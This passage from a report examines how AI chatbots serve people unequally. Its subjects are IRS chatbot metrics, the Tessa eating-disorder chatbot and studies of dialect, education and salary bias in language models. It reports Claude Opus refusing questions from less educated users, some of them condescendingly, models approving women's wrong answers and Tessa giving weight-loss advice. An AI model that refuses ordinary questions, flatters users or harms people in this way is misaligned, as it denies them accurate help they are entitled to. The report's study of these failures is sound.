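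IRS officials have treated containment as a sign of success. In 2022 Guillot wrote that 42% of the collection chatbot's 450,000 interactions had been "resolved" without reaching staff, and that the voice bots had "contained" 40% of their calls. He admitted that the people in that 42% had got what they needed only "in theory", since a small percentage might have chosen to disconnect.

Later phone figures suggest that the percentage may not be small. According to the University of San Diego's *IRS Increases Use of Chatbots* (2025), callers set up a payment plan or got the information they wanted in 22.5% of calls in 2024, and about 67% of calls needed a transfer to a live agent. If those groups don't overlap, about 10% of calls ended with neither result, so nearly a third of the 33% of calls that were "contained" would be failures. This is only a rough check, because the article is a secondary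 source and doesn't explain how the IRS judged what callers wanted.

Measures of phone service can hide the same problem. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* describes an IRS formula for "level of service" that counts a call completed by a voice bot as answered. If 100 callers want a human and 50 reach one, the level of service is 50%. If a voice bot then completes another 100 calls, the level rises to 75%, although no more callers have reached a human. The formula also leaves out callers who hang up before joining the queue. The IRS says it replaced its level-of-service measure for its main account lines in January 2026.

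The live chat figures look better too, because the IRS doesn't count people who leave before a member of staff joins. Excluding them would raise the resolved share in TIGTA's figures from 46% to about 58%. "Resolved" also includes cases in which staff sent the taxpayer to another part of the IRS, whether or not the problem was solved there.

Even these numbers are unreliable. The IRS's reports showed one member of staff handling 603 chats at once, when the system allows three. The software probably miscalculates the length of chats, perhaps because staff forget to close finished ones. Staff also recorded about 22,600 more outcomes than there were chats, because they sometimes chose several outcomes for one chat. Managers knew that the totals did not match but had not investigated. TIGTA concluded that the IRS had made live chat permanent in June 2025 without being able to tell whether the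 service was working. The agency had also said that its chatbots reduced phone calls, but it could not support this claim.

### What to measure instead

A deployer should measure what share of the people who contact it get their problem solved, through any channel. It should count people instead of contacts, because someone who tries the chatbot twice and then phones has one problem. When a task leaves a record, the deployer can check the outcome directly. If 1,000 people ask the benefits office's chatbot how to appeal, the office can see how many appeals arrive on time, though some people will sensibly decide not to appeal.

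Other tasks leave no such record. The deployer can check whether people come back with the same problem within two weeks, but a person who doesn't return may have given up. It can also survey users, but people who left in frustration seldom respond. A stronger test is to show the staff button earlier to a random half of users and compare how many problems get solved in each half. If the earlier button sends more people to staff and many more problems are solved, the old design was keeping people from getting help. The deployer should also track how many of the people who ask for a human reach one, how long it takes to solve their problems, and whether these results differ by language, age and disability.

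Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, has asked the IRS for something similar. She leads the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS that helps taxpayers and reports to Congress. Her office recommended that the IRS evaluate its chatbots and voice bots partly on whether the IRS resolved the taxpayer's issue. The IRS replied that it already surveys users, asking whether the bot helped and inviting comments, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*. Collins's office answered that satisfaction scores don't explain why a conversation failed.

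TIGTA found that the collection chatbot asked people two survey questions, then thanked them for feedback that it said the IRS was collecting to improve the service. IRS officials told the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers, and the survey had no space for comments. The IRS has several chatbots, so its reply to Collins may be true of others. In IRS surveys, 80% of taxpayers found the chatbots unhelpful, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, which cites Collins's January 2026 report. Unhappy users may be more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

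The IRS agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations and said it had already carried out four, including regular reviews of how well staff handle chats. It promised to look into better data and a survey of live chat users. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) quotes the written response of Lia Colbert, an IRS commissioner. She accepted that the agency needs better measures, but called the chat programme valuable and widely used, with millions of users a year and automated help at any hour. She added that it had grown quickly while the workforce was changing. TIGTA (2026) lists its recommendation on the links, keywords and Spanish search as open.

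### Two warnings from 2023

The problem was already familiar in banking. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, estimated in *Chatbots in consumer finance* (June 2023) that about 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. It also found that all ten of the largest US commercial banks had one. Customers complained of "doom loops", in which the chatbot kept giving unhelpful replies and offered no way to reach a person.

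The regulator was especially concerned about customers disputing a charge. US law gives people certain rights when they report an error, and a customer may report one without using the legal term for it. If the chatbot doesn't recognise the message as a dispute, the bank may never begin the investigation it owes the customer, who may believe it is already under way. The regulator drew on complaints, which show that these problems happen but not how often.

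In the other case, a US charity, the National Eating Disorders Association, decided in 2023 to close its helpline, which was staffed by employees and volunteers, and planned to offer a chatbot called Tessa. The helpline's employees had recently voted to form a union. The charity denied that this was the reason for the closure and cited growing demand and legal risk.

Researchers designed Tessa as a scripted chatbot to help prevent eating disorders and tested it in a trial. The company that ran it later added generative AI. Just before the helpline was due to close, users reported that Tessa was giving weight-loss advice, which can make an eating disorder worse. The charity took Tessa offline but still closed the helpline, leaving people without either service.

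Tessa's bad advice attracted most of the attention, but the plan would have had a weakness even if the chatbot had kept to its script. A programme of prewritten lessons cannot listen to a frightened caller and help her find treatment, as a person can. Evidence that a chatbot does its own job well therefore does not show that it can replace a different service.

### When a chatbot makes access easier

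The alternative to a chatbot is often a long queue. Guillot reports that the service level provided by IRS collection staff fell from about 70% in 2014 to 38% in 2021. After the bots arrived, the number of calls answered rose by 30% in less than a year. That figure counts calls the bots handled, so it doesn't show that 30% more people got help, but many callers did avoid the hold queue.

Many people are also content to use a machine for routine business. About 98% of the individual returns the IRS processed by mid-April 2026 were filed electronically, and Collins says most of those taxpayers had a smooth experience. The Taxpayer Advocacy Panel, the citizens' panel that criticised the chatbots, included in its 2025 recommendations expanding secure chatbots and live chat to cut phone waits, while keeping in-person help. A chatbot may also make it easier for people ashamed of a debt to ask for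 help, and deaf people may find typing far easier than a phone call.

Evgeny Kagan, who has studied the IRS bots at Johns Hopkins University, estimates that they can resolve 30% to 40% of inquiries. In his view, taxpayers are willing to use chatbots but dislike having to get through one stage before they reach another. Simple arithmetic shows when that extra stage is worthwhile. Suppose the wait for a human is q minutes, the chatbot takes b minutes and it solves the problem with probability p. Going straight to a human costs q minutes of waiting, and trying the chatbot first costs b + (1 − p)q on average. The chatbot saves time when

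b < p × q

If p is the 2024 phone success rate of 22.5%, a bot on the IRS line for payment plans, where callers spent an average of 45 minutes on hold in 2026, saves time if it takes less than about 10 minutes. On the line for tax law questions, with a 4-minute hold, it would have to finish in under a minute. The formula leaves out the benefit to other callers, since each problem the bot solves shortens the queue. It also leaves out how the lost time is distributed. A caller with an unusual problem that no bot can solve loses those minutes every time, so a fair design lets her skip the bot.

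### Who gets left behind

Callers with unusual problems are often the ones who most need help. Collins describes a growing divide in the tax system between people whose business fits the automated route and those whose business doesn't. Her office says people who may struggle with online tools include older and disabled people, people with limited English, and people who lack a bank account or reliable internet access. For some of them, the phone is the only way to resolve a problem. She supports "digital-first" service as long as it does not become digital-only.

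Her office bases this on its casework and complaints, and does not report how often the chatbots fail each group. Those figures would be useful because an overall success rate can hide a large gap between groups. For example, if 10% of users have limited English and a chatbot works for 40% of them and 80% of everyone else, its overall success rate is 76%.

A chatbot can keep people from a service if it doesn't offer a language they speak. In *Chatbot and Live Chat Technology* (2025), the Taxpayer Advocacy Panel asked the IRS to add languages other than English and Spanish to another of its chatbots. The IRS declined, saying that a presidential order making English the official language had made it uncertain whether more languages could be added. A Vietnamese speaker who cannot use either version has to phone, and waits in the same queue as everyone else the chatbot couldn't help.

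### Designing the handover

A chatbot should always show users a way to ask for a person, which the law may require in some places. But people who are confused or embarrassed may not ask, so the chatbot should also offer help when a conversation is going badly. The panel suggested handing over when a user seems frustrated or repeats a question. The IRS rejected the idea because users of its chatbot pick from menus and cannot type, so the chatbot cannot detect frustration. But software can easily count a user's visits to the opening menu, and the third visit is a reasonable time to offer a person.

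A chatbot should immediately offer to transfer the user to a person when the subject is urgent, such as a stopped payment or a deadline two days away, however confident it is in its answer. The user shouldn't have to go through three failed attempts first. The chatbot should also make the offer immediately when a rule stops it from answering, as with the office's ban on discussing appeals.

When a chatbot transfers someone to staff, the staff should receive the conversation so far and any proof of identity the person has already given, so that the person doesn't have to start again. People should also see the expected wait before they join the queue, and be able to leave a phone number instead of holding. If no staff are available before an appeal deadline, a benefits office could treat the time of a person's first message as the date of their appeal, so that nobody loses the right to appeal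 because of the office's own queue.

All of this needs staff, and while they wait for calls they aren't working on other people's cases. In the 2023 filing season, when the IRS was aiming to answer calls quickly, its phone staff spent up to 34% of their time waiting for calls. Collins's office calculates that in those nearly 1.3 million hours they could have closed more than 1.5 million cases from the backlog of letters and account problems. In 2026 the IRS chose to answer fewer calls so that staff could work through that backlog, and Collins supported the decision even though callers waited longer.

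Callbacks could ease this conflict, because staff can return calls between other cases. They would help less at the IRS, where staff cannot easily switch between phone work and correspondence. They also work less well for people who cannot easily take a private call during office hours, such as those who share a phone or would have to answer in the middle of a shift.

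## How chatbots treat people unequally in conversation

Two people with equal access to a chatbot can ask it the same thing and get different help, as the claimant who wrote in her second language and her neighbour did at the invented benefits office. Researchers test for such gaps by changing the details a chatbot is given, or could infer, about the person asking. Some found almost no difference and others found large ones, mostly because they changed different details and scored the answers differently.

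### How a model picks up who is asking

Users often say who they are, as in "I'm a refugee and I have a job interview on Monday". Some chatbots also store facts about their users and give them to the model in later conversations, even weeks later. According to *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time.

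A first name can suggest a person's sex and ethnicity. Grammar and word choice can suggest their region, schooling and first language, even when their name is hidden. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work in which nine open models detected demographic identity from the wording of résumés that had no identifying details.

These clues differ greatly in strength. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, gave three models questions with some clue that the user was Black, then asked the models to guess the user's race. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" 99% of the time when the text stated the user's race. It guessed this for 9% to 36% of first names, depending on the list, for about 10% of questions in dialect, and for under 2% of users when the only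 clue was an earlier conversation. When there was no clue, GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown", while two small open models guessed "white" for nearly everyone.

A model can treat someone differently without guessing their race. OLMo 2, one of the small models, never guessed that people writing in dialect were Black, yet its advice changed more with dialect than that of the other two.

### How training turns clues into different answers

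A model may learn prejudices from its training text. It may also learn to answer careful questions more carefully than muddled ones, since careful questions probably get careful replies more often on the web. Some ways of writing are also scarce in the training text. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite research that found African American English in only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove it.

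Human ratings can add to the problem. Haq and Saldías also cite evidence that the reward models trained on these ratings often score text in this dialect lower. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) suggest that if raters who know little about a subject reward agreement, a model may learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

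Safety training makes models more careful with some subjects and words, including words that name a group. Haq and Saldías collected over 24,000 short answers from two small open models. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black, and less often when the request was in dialect. Answers to the dialect requests were also more negative in tone, especially on politics and religion. The dialect request was a single scripted sentence, so the result may not hold for the many ways people write.

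### The counterfactual test

Most of these studies use a counterfactual test, which asks the same question twice with one personal attribute changed and compares the answers. The result is an average:

average gap = sum of (score with A − score with B) ÷ number of questions

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot 1,000 questions about benefits, once as Emily and once as Lakisha, and gives each answer 1 point if it contains the right deadline. If Emily's answers earn 900 points and Lakisha's earn 870, the average gap is 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3 percentage points.

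Some differences in how a chatbot answers men and women are due to chance, because it can answer the same person differently on a second try. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of a request for project ideas for "ECE", which ChatGPT sometimes interprets as education and sometimes as engineering. If it picks each half the time for everybody, then in a quarter of random pairs of one woman and one man, the woman gets education and the man gets engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, the reverse happens. They subtract the second rate from the first, which here leaves zero. If women got education 60% of the time and men 40%, the two rates would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, leaving a net rate of 20%.

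An average can also hide gaps that run in opposite directions. If a chatbot tells women to ask for $2,000 more than men for half the jobs and $2,000 less for the other half, the average gap is zero. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) also averages the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their direction, which would give $2,000 in this example. But that measure counts random variation as a gap.

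Because nothing else changes between the two versions, a gap larger than chance would produce must come from the detail that the tester swapped. It is harder to tell which aspect of that detail the model responded to. A name suggests social class as well as race, and rewriting a question in dialect also changes its reading level. Tonneau and colleagues found that reading level helped predict all three models' answers on every kind of advice they tested.

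The test also misses differences in what people ask and how they write. Swapping the claimant's name with her neighbour's would probably have shown no gap, because her trouble came from her wording. Eloundou and colleagues point out that a chatbot that never responds has no name bias, so a gap of zero does not guarantee good service.

### Dialect prejudice

The best-known evidence of hidden prejudice comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They used a method from linguistics in which listeners hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speakers. In one version, the researchers paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English and, without mentioning race, asked 12 models what kind of person would say each one.

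When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 produced words such as "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". For people who wrote in African American English, it produced "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". Hofmann and colleagues compared the associations made by the language models they tested with surveys of Americans' stereotypes going back to 1933. The models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes the surveys had recorded.

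The models also matched dialect speakers with less prestigious jobs and judged them more harshly in invented trials. When the only evidence was a text written by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of standard speakers. For first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of dialect speakers and 22.8% of standard speakers. No court works like this, but the experiment shows that a model can rate someone lower because of grammar alone. That could affect how much a chatbot explains to users or how readily it accepts their account, even when they are asking about a tax form, not asking to have their character judged.

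Hofmann and colleagues found that training on human feedback reduced open prejudice in GPT-3.5 but left hidden prejudice largely unchanged. Compared with GPT-3, an earlier version trained without this feedback, GPT-3.5 associated much kinder words with African Americans but about equally negative words with African American English. The researchers think this is because people who filter data and rate answers recognise open insults and mark them down, but few notice when a model has a lower opinion of someone who writes "they be" instead of "they are", so the model isn't trained to change it. Developers who test only for open prejudice may then conclude that they have solved the problem. Larger models understood the dialect better but showed more hidden prejudice.

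Most of those models are now obsolete, but some newer ones show the same pattern. Kondapally and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate the same pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and politeness. All three generally rated the standard version higher on good traits and lower on bad ones. The gaps were small to moderate when the models rated one tweet at a time and mostly grew when they rated both together. For DeepSeek-V3, the gaps grew by about half on average.

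When the models rated tweets side by side, telling them which dialect each tweet was in widened the gaps further for two of the three. Kondapally and colleagues think this contradicts the earlier finding that models judge people more favourably when race is stated openly. The results may be compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people, while Kondapally and colleagues named a way of speaking, which raters may be less alert to. None of the three models is close to today's best, so it is unclear how strong the prejudice is in the chatbots most people now use.

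### Less education and weaker English

Poole-Dayan and colleagues at MIT, whose work is the basis for the warning about vulnerable users near the start of this report, tested whether the quality of answers depends on who is asking. They put a short biography of the user before each question and varied the user's education, level of English and country of origin. They used 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams, and compared the answers with those to the same questions without a biography.

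GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 were all significantly less accurate on the questions about misconceptions when the user had little education or was a non-native English speaker. The effects were weaker on the science questions, where GPT-4's small drop for less educated users could have been due to chance. Accuracy fell most for users with both little education and limited English.

Claude Opus also declined almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography, although it answered many of the same questions correctly for other users. The other two models showed no such rise. In one refusal, Claude wrote that the question seemed outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The researchers judged about 44% of its refusals to less educated users condescending, patronising or mocking, and some imitated broken English.

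The refusal about the village may have been an attempt to avoid misleading someone who couldn't check the answer, but it left her knowing less than a professor who asked the same thing. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because few people introduce themselves before asking a science question and, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept, the invented biographies were caricatures. But they argue that a chatbot's stored memories of a user could have a similar effect without the user repeating anything.

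In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) came closer to ordinary use by taking real requests for help with writing, many of them in Chinese. They had a model translate the Chinese requests into English of varying quality, then gave 5,000 of the English versions to 34 open models. When a request was poorly organised, thin in content or limited in vocabulary, the reply tended to be weaker in the same way, though the models did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes.

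Each one-point improvement in one aspect of the user's English, on a scale from 1 to 4, raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Going from worst to best on one aspect would therefore add about 0.1 to 0.4 points. This effect is modest, but people with weak English often have trouble with several aspects at once. The scores came from another model and only moderately matched those of human judges. The mistakes in English were also generated by a model and may differ from those of real learners. The study suggests that misspelling "appeal" probably mattered less for the claimant at the benefits office than a jumbled question.

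Outright refusals now seem rarer, at least in medicine. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused none in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. These figures include only replies with no useful information, so they would leave out vague or incomplete answers like those Spanish speakers often got in the election tests.

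### Low rates for names

In OpenAI's study, Eloundou and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT is fair to the person using it, which they call "first-person fairness", as distinct from "third-person fairness" to people whom a system ranks, such as job applicants. They took real first messages from ChatGPT users, had six OpenAI models answer each one for users with different names, and had GPT-4o judge whether the differences fitted a harmful stereotype. For gender, the net rate of harmful stereotyping in a random sample of chats was below 0.1% for every model. They found no significant difference in the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers by gender or race.

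The rate was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where the old GPT-3.5 exceeded 2%. Every other model stayed below 1% on every task.

Human raters largely agreed with GPT-4o about gender stereotypes (a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect) but much less about Hispanic users (0.34), so the findings on race are less certain. OpenAI was also assessing its own products, using chats that outsiders cannot see, but it published the method, so other researchers can repeat the test on public chats.

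A low rate can still affect many people. If the user's name led to a harmful stereotype in 0.1% of 100 million conversations, 100,000 conversations would be affected. If the chatbot knew the name in only 15% of the 100 million, the number would be 15,000. Both numbers are rough upper estimates, because the measured rates were below 0.1% and came from comparing pairs of answers. No single user would notice, because each sees only one answer.

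Newer models also do well when only a name changes. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after a correction for the number of tests. The study could have missed small effects, and it covers decisions about other people rather than answers to users. Vohra and Ravikiran also warn that a result for names may not apply to dialect.

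### Salary advice

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) found much larger gaps when models gave salary advice. They asked four models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, what salary to request for a junior or senior job in Denver. They changed only the user's stated sex, ethnicity or migrant status, and repeated each question 30 times.

In 111 of 400 comparisons between groups, or 27.8%, the salaries chatbots suggested differed significantly. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 20 such differences. Women often got substantially lower suggestions than men, and refugees mostly got lower ones than people who called themselves expatriates. When the researchers combined the traits with the highest averages into one persona and those with the lowest into another, the "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher suggestions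 than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests.

The same models had shown almost no gap on a multiple-choice quiz, where only 5 of 720 comparisons were significant and only 2 remained so after correction. The two results aren't fully comparable, because in the quiz the researchers told the model to play a woman or a migrant, while in the salary test the user was the woman or migrant.

In a third experiment, users asked whether their quiz answers were right. Where the models treated the sexes differently, they approved women's answers more often, including wrong ones. Some women therefore got worse information, even though a count of approvals alone would make it look as if women were treated better.

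Tonneau and colleagues tested salary advice again in 14.8 million prompts that also covered health and legal questions. In all three models they tested, including GPT-5.2, some clues about race led to higher suggested salaries for Black users and others led to lower ones. In 32.4% of cases across all their tests, a researcher using only one kind of clue would have reached a different conclusion about which race the model favoured than the majority of clues indicated. For gender the figure was 22.6%. The majority could be wrong too, but testing with names alone is not enough to show that a model favours one group.

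### Why a low rate and a large gap can both be true

| Study | What changed | What was scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | User's name | Net gender stereotypes in random chats | Under 0.1% |
| Eloundou and colleagues | User's name | Net gender stereotypes in GPT-3.5's stories | Over 2% |
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Short biography | Claude Opus's refusals | 3.6% without, almost 11% with |
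| Sorokovikova and colleagues | One stated trait | Salary comparisons with a significant gap | 27.8% |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Applicant's name | Planned comparisons with a significant gap | 0 of 36 |

OpenAI's 0.1% is a share of pairs of answers, while the 27.8% is a share of comparisons between groups, each based on many answers. The 27.8% also doesn't measure how much money anyone would lose. A model that always advised women to ask for $500 less could produce a significant gap in every comparison, but occasional advice to a woman to ask for $20,000 less might not produce any.

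The overall rate of stereotyped answers also depends on what people ask about. Most chats are about things like code or recipes, where the user's sex seldom matters to the answer, and these lower the average. Suppose that 1% of chats are about salaries, and that a chatbot gives stereotyped advice in 5% of those and treats everybody alike in all other chats. The overall rate would be 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%, which is within OpenAI's finding, even though one in 20 people who ask about pay would get stereotyped advice.

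A name is also a much weaker clue than a sentence such as "I am a refugee", which helps explain why studies of names tend to find less unequal treatment than studies of biographies. Talat and Blodgett warn that different measures of bias may give conflicting results or fail to reflect a technology's real-world effects. A deployer therefore cannot rely on a developer's overall score to tell whether its own users get equal help.

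### Tailoring or discrimination

Users would want some differences in how a chatbot answers them. It should mention pregnancy when a pregnant woman asks about a medicine, and tell a tenant in Texas about Texas law. Eloundou and colleagues give arguments for and against tailoring answers to a user's name. They note that an answer that suits most people with a given name may be more useful on average, but that a name doesn't reliably reveal anything about the person. In their tests, models sometimes recommended Asian restaurants to users with Asian-sounding names. Some of those users may have been pleased, but others would have received a suggestion based on a stereotype.

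Before calling a difference in answers bias, it makes sense to ask whether an attribute such as race or sex changes the right answer. Tonneau and colleagues therefore used only health questions where the need for care didn't depend on race or sex, and salary questions that already gave the job, location, education and experience. Any remaining difference between groups then counts as bias.

Salary advice is harder when the question leaves those details out, as in the study by Sorokovikova and colleagues. The user had asked what to request as an opening offer, and the model could have asked about her qualifications. A lower figure for a refugee is arguably a realistic forecast of her pay, since she is less likely to have local qualifications or contacts, but she wanted a figure to start negotiating from. If the model lowers that figure because employers have tended to pay people like her less,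 and she follows the advice, it helps keep her pay low.

A fair rule for language is that a chatbot may change the wording of an answer but not leave out what the person needs. Short sentences and common words would have suited the claimant who wrote in her second language, but she still needed the deadline, the form and the exception for late appeals. A chatbot should also adapt more readily to what users have told it than to what it has guessed about them, because they can correct their own statements but may never find out about a guess.

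### What reduces the gap

**Training on feedback** reduces some bias. Eloundou and colleagues compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage that adjusts a model towards answers that score well, and found harmful gender stereotypes roughly 3 to 12 times less common afterwards. When a user named Melissa asked an early version of GPT-4o mini "What is 44:4", it replied with a ratio of adults to infants, while a user named Anthony got an answer about chromosomes. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. This improvement was in bias based on names, and the results on dialect suggest that such training works best on prejudice that the people or programs scoring the answers can recognise.

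**Training on matched pairs** is meant to reduce hidden bias. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to give a tweet in dialect the same trait scores it had given the standard version. When the model saw one tweet at a time, the training narrowed the gap in scores for about half of the traits, including laziness and incoherence, but widened it for others, including intelligence. Results were also mixed when the model saw both tweets together. Instructing a model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the effect varied with the wording and from one run to the next.

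**Withholding personal details** from the model is easy, and a benefits chatbot doesn't need a user's first name to state a deadline. But the model can still infer a lot about users from their writing, and it would lose details it sometimes needs, such as a disability that changes which rules apply. A deployer could instead tell the model when to use personal details. When ChatGPT users filled in a profile, OpenAI told the model that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests. Stereotypes were about twice as common when the name came from ChatGPT's memory feature as when it came from the profile, and the instruction may partly explain this.

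**Rewriting the question** in clear standard English before the model answers might help people who write as the claimant did. Zhou and colleagues' results make this plausible, though they did not test it. The rewriting could also introduce errors. Haq and Saldías cite evidence that models often distort the sentiment of text in African American English. The chatbot would need to show the user its version and let her correct it, which would give her more to read in her second language.

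A deployer can check for gaps in its own service. The benefits office could ask people with different backgrounds to put the same 200 questions in their own words, and count how many answers contain the deadline, the form and any exception that matters. This would catch gaps caused by how people phrase their questions, which a name swap misses. A difference of 3 percentage points would be only six answers out of 200, which could easily be luck, so the test would not catch gaps that small.

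## How chatbot judgements carry unfairness into jobs, credit and housing

A chatbot can also treat people unfairly who never use it. A recruiter with 300 applications for one job may ask a chatbot to pick the best 20. A bank clerk may ask it whether a loan looks safe, and a letting agent may ask for a summary of each would-be tenant. The applicants see only the result and may not know that a language model was involved.

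### How a model's output enters a decision

A ranking determines whose application a person reads. If a recruiter has 300 applications and reads only the top 20, the model has in effect rejected the other 280. A summary determines what the reader knows about an applicant. If it mentions that she was out of work for two years but not that she was caring for her father, the recruiter may turn her down without opening her CV. When the model recommends approving or denying an application, accepting the recommendation takes less work than checking it.

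A person still formally makes the decisions about jobs, credit and housing. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

### Measuring unequal selection

The usual American measure is the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

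If a model recommends 30% of the applicants from one group and 50% of those from another, the ratio of the two rates is 0.6. Under the "four-fifths" guideline, a ratio below 0.8 can lead to an investigation if the difference is also too large to be explained by chance. A low ratio does not prove that the employer broke the law.

The ratio can be low even when the gap in percentage points is small. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a 2004 experiment in which researchers sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. The gap was about 3.2 points because few applicants of either race got a callback, but the ratio was 0.67. The same gap between selection rates of 50% and 46.8% would give a ratio of 0.94.

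Combining results from different jobs can hide a low ratio in some of them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company pymetrics had screened them all, using machine-learning models (not language models) to score how applicants played online games. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. But in about one in ten positions, the ratio for Black applicants fell below the guideline. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people.

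### When past decisions become the standard

To build each model, pymetrics took at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role as examples of success and compared their play with that of random people from its database. The model therefore treats applicants as suitable if they play like current staff. If an employer has mostly hired from one group, the model may favour habits that are common in that group but irrelevant to the work. Pymetrics did not ask about race in the games and tried to remove bias from every model, but some positions still had low ratios. The records do not show whether the choice of staff caused them.

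A recruiter who pastes the CVs of three star employees into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for more people like them can get much the same effect as using a model trained on data about the employer's own staff. The chatbot has also been trained on text about a society in which some groups have long held the better jobs.

An employer could instead train or test the model on how well people do the job. That is better, but managers' ratings can also be biased, and they exist only for people the employer hired.

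### When outcomes return as new data

An employer doesn't learn how rejected applicants would have performed, and a lender sees repayments only from people it lent to. If a model wrongly gives a group low scores, the employer or lender therefore gets little evidence that could be used to correct it.

Suppose two groups each send 1,000 equally able applicants to a company, and it hires 50% of one group and 30% of the other on a model's advice. It now has 500 recruits from the first group and 300 from the second. If it uses them as the examples of success for its next model, 62.5% of the examples will come from the first group, even if nobody at the company is prejudiced.

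Rejection also changes the applicant's record. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that longer unemployment lowers a person's chance of later interviews. A second employer's model may correctly detect a long gap in someone's CV that the first employer's model helped to create.

Most of the evidence that language models create such loops comes from simulations. *AI Doesn't Just Inherit Hiring Bias, It Invents New Ones*, an article by the recruitment company SocialTalent, describes an experiment with four fictional ethnic groups that had identical odds of success. The models formed stereotypes from their own earlier hiring decisions, and their segregation scores were about 65% higher than those of people in the original psychology experiment. The stereotypes cannot have come from the training text, because the groups did not exist, but the experiment tested only one artificial scenario.

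An employer can weaken the loop by interviewing some of the people the model ranked low and recording how well those it hires do the job. This takes a few hours of interviews. A similar test is more expensive for a lender, because some of the extra loans will not be repaid.

### When many institutions use the same model

A person rejected by one biased recruiter can usually apply elsewhere, but this helps less if the next employer uses the same model. Suppose five employers each reject half of their applicants. If they judge independently, the chance that all five reject a given person is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If all five use the same judgement, the chance is 50%. Each employer rejects half of its applicants in both cases, so an inspector who checked them one at a time would see no difference.

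Even partial sharing makes rejection by all five much more likely. If all five follow the shared judgement for 30% of applicants and judge the rest independently, the chance that all five reject an applicant is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.03, or about 17%, compared with about 3% if they judge every applicant independently.

The pymetrics records show something similar in real hiring. The models rejected 10% of people who applied for four positions from all four, and 4% of those who applied for ten from all ten. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If the decisions were independent, that rate would mean about 3% of people were rejected from all four positions and 0.02% from all ten. This comparison is rough because rejection rates varied between positions, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for that and still found that more people were rejected from every position they applied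 for than independence predicts.

One cause is that pymetrics kept and reused each person's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone for most of a year. Some employers also shared the same model.

Some applicants may have been poor candidates for every job, and the researchers had no separate measure of ability. They compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, rejection by every company was about as common as it would be if the companies decided independently. This supports the view that the shared supplier made a difference. But the comparison treats several similar résumés as one applicant, which may hide some agreement among those companies.

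Pymetrics ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. In a more realistic version, where people applied only to jobs related to those they had already tried, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%. They would have needed 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Sharing a model isn't always bad for applicants. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) summarises theoretical work in which a shared algorithm leaves employers worse off but can raise the average welfare of applicants. Five employers may all make an offer to the same person, and four of them then have to look further down their lists. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) warns against condemning shared algorithms by a quick analogy with farming, where a single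 crop is vulnerable to a single disease. A shared model that is accurate and fair could well be better than a hundred careless recruiters, but its mistakes fall on the same people repeatedly.

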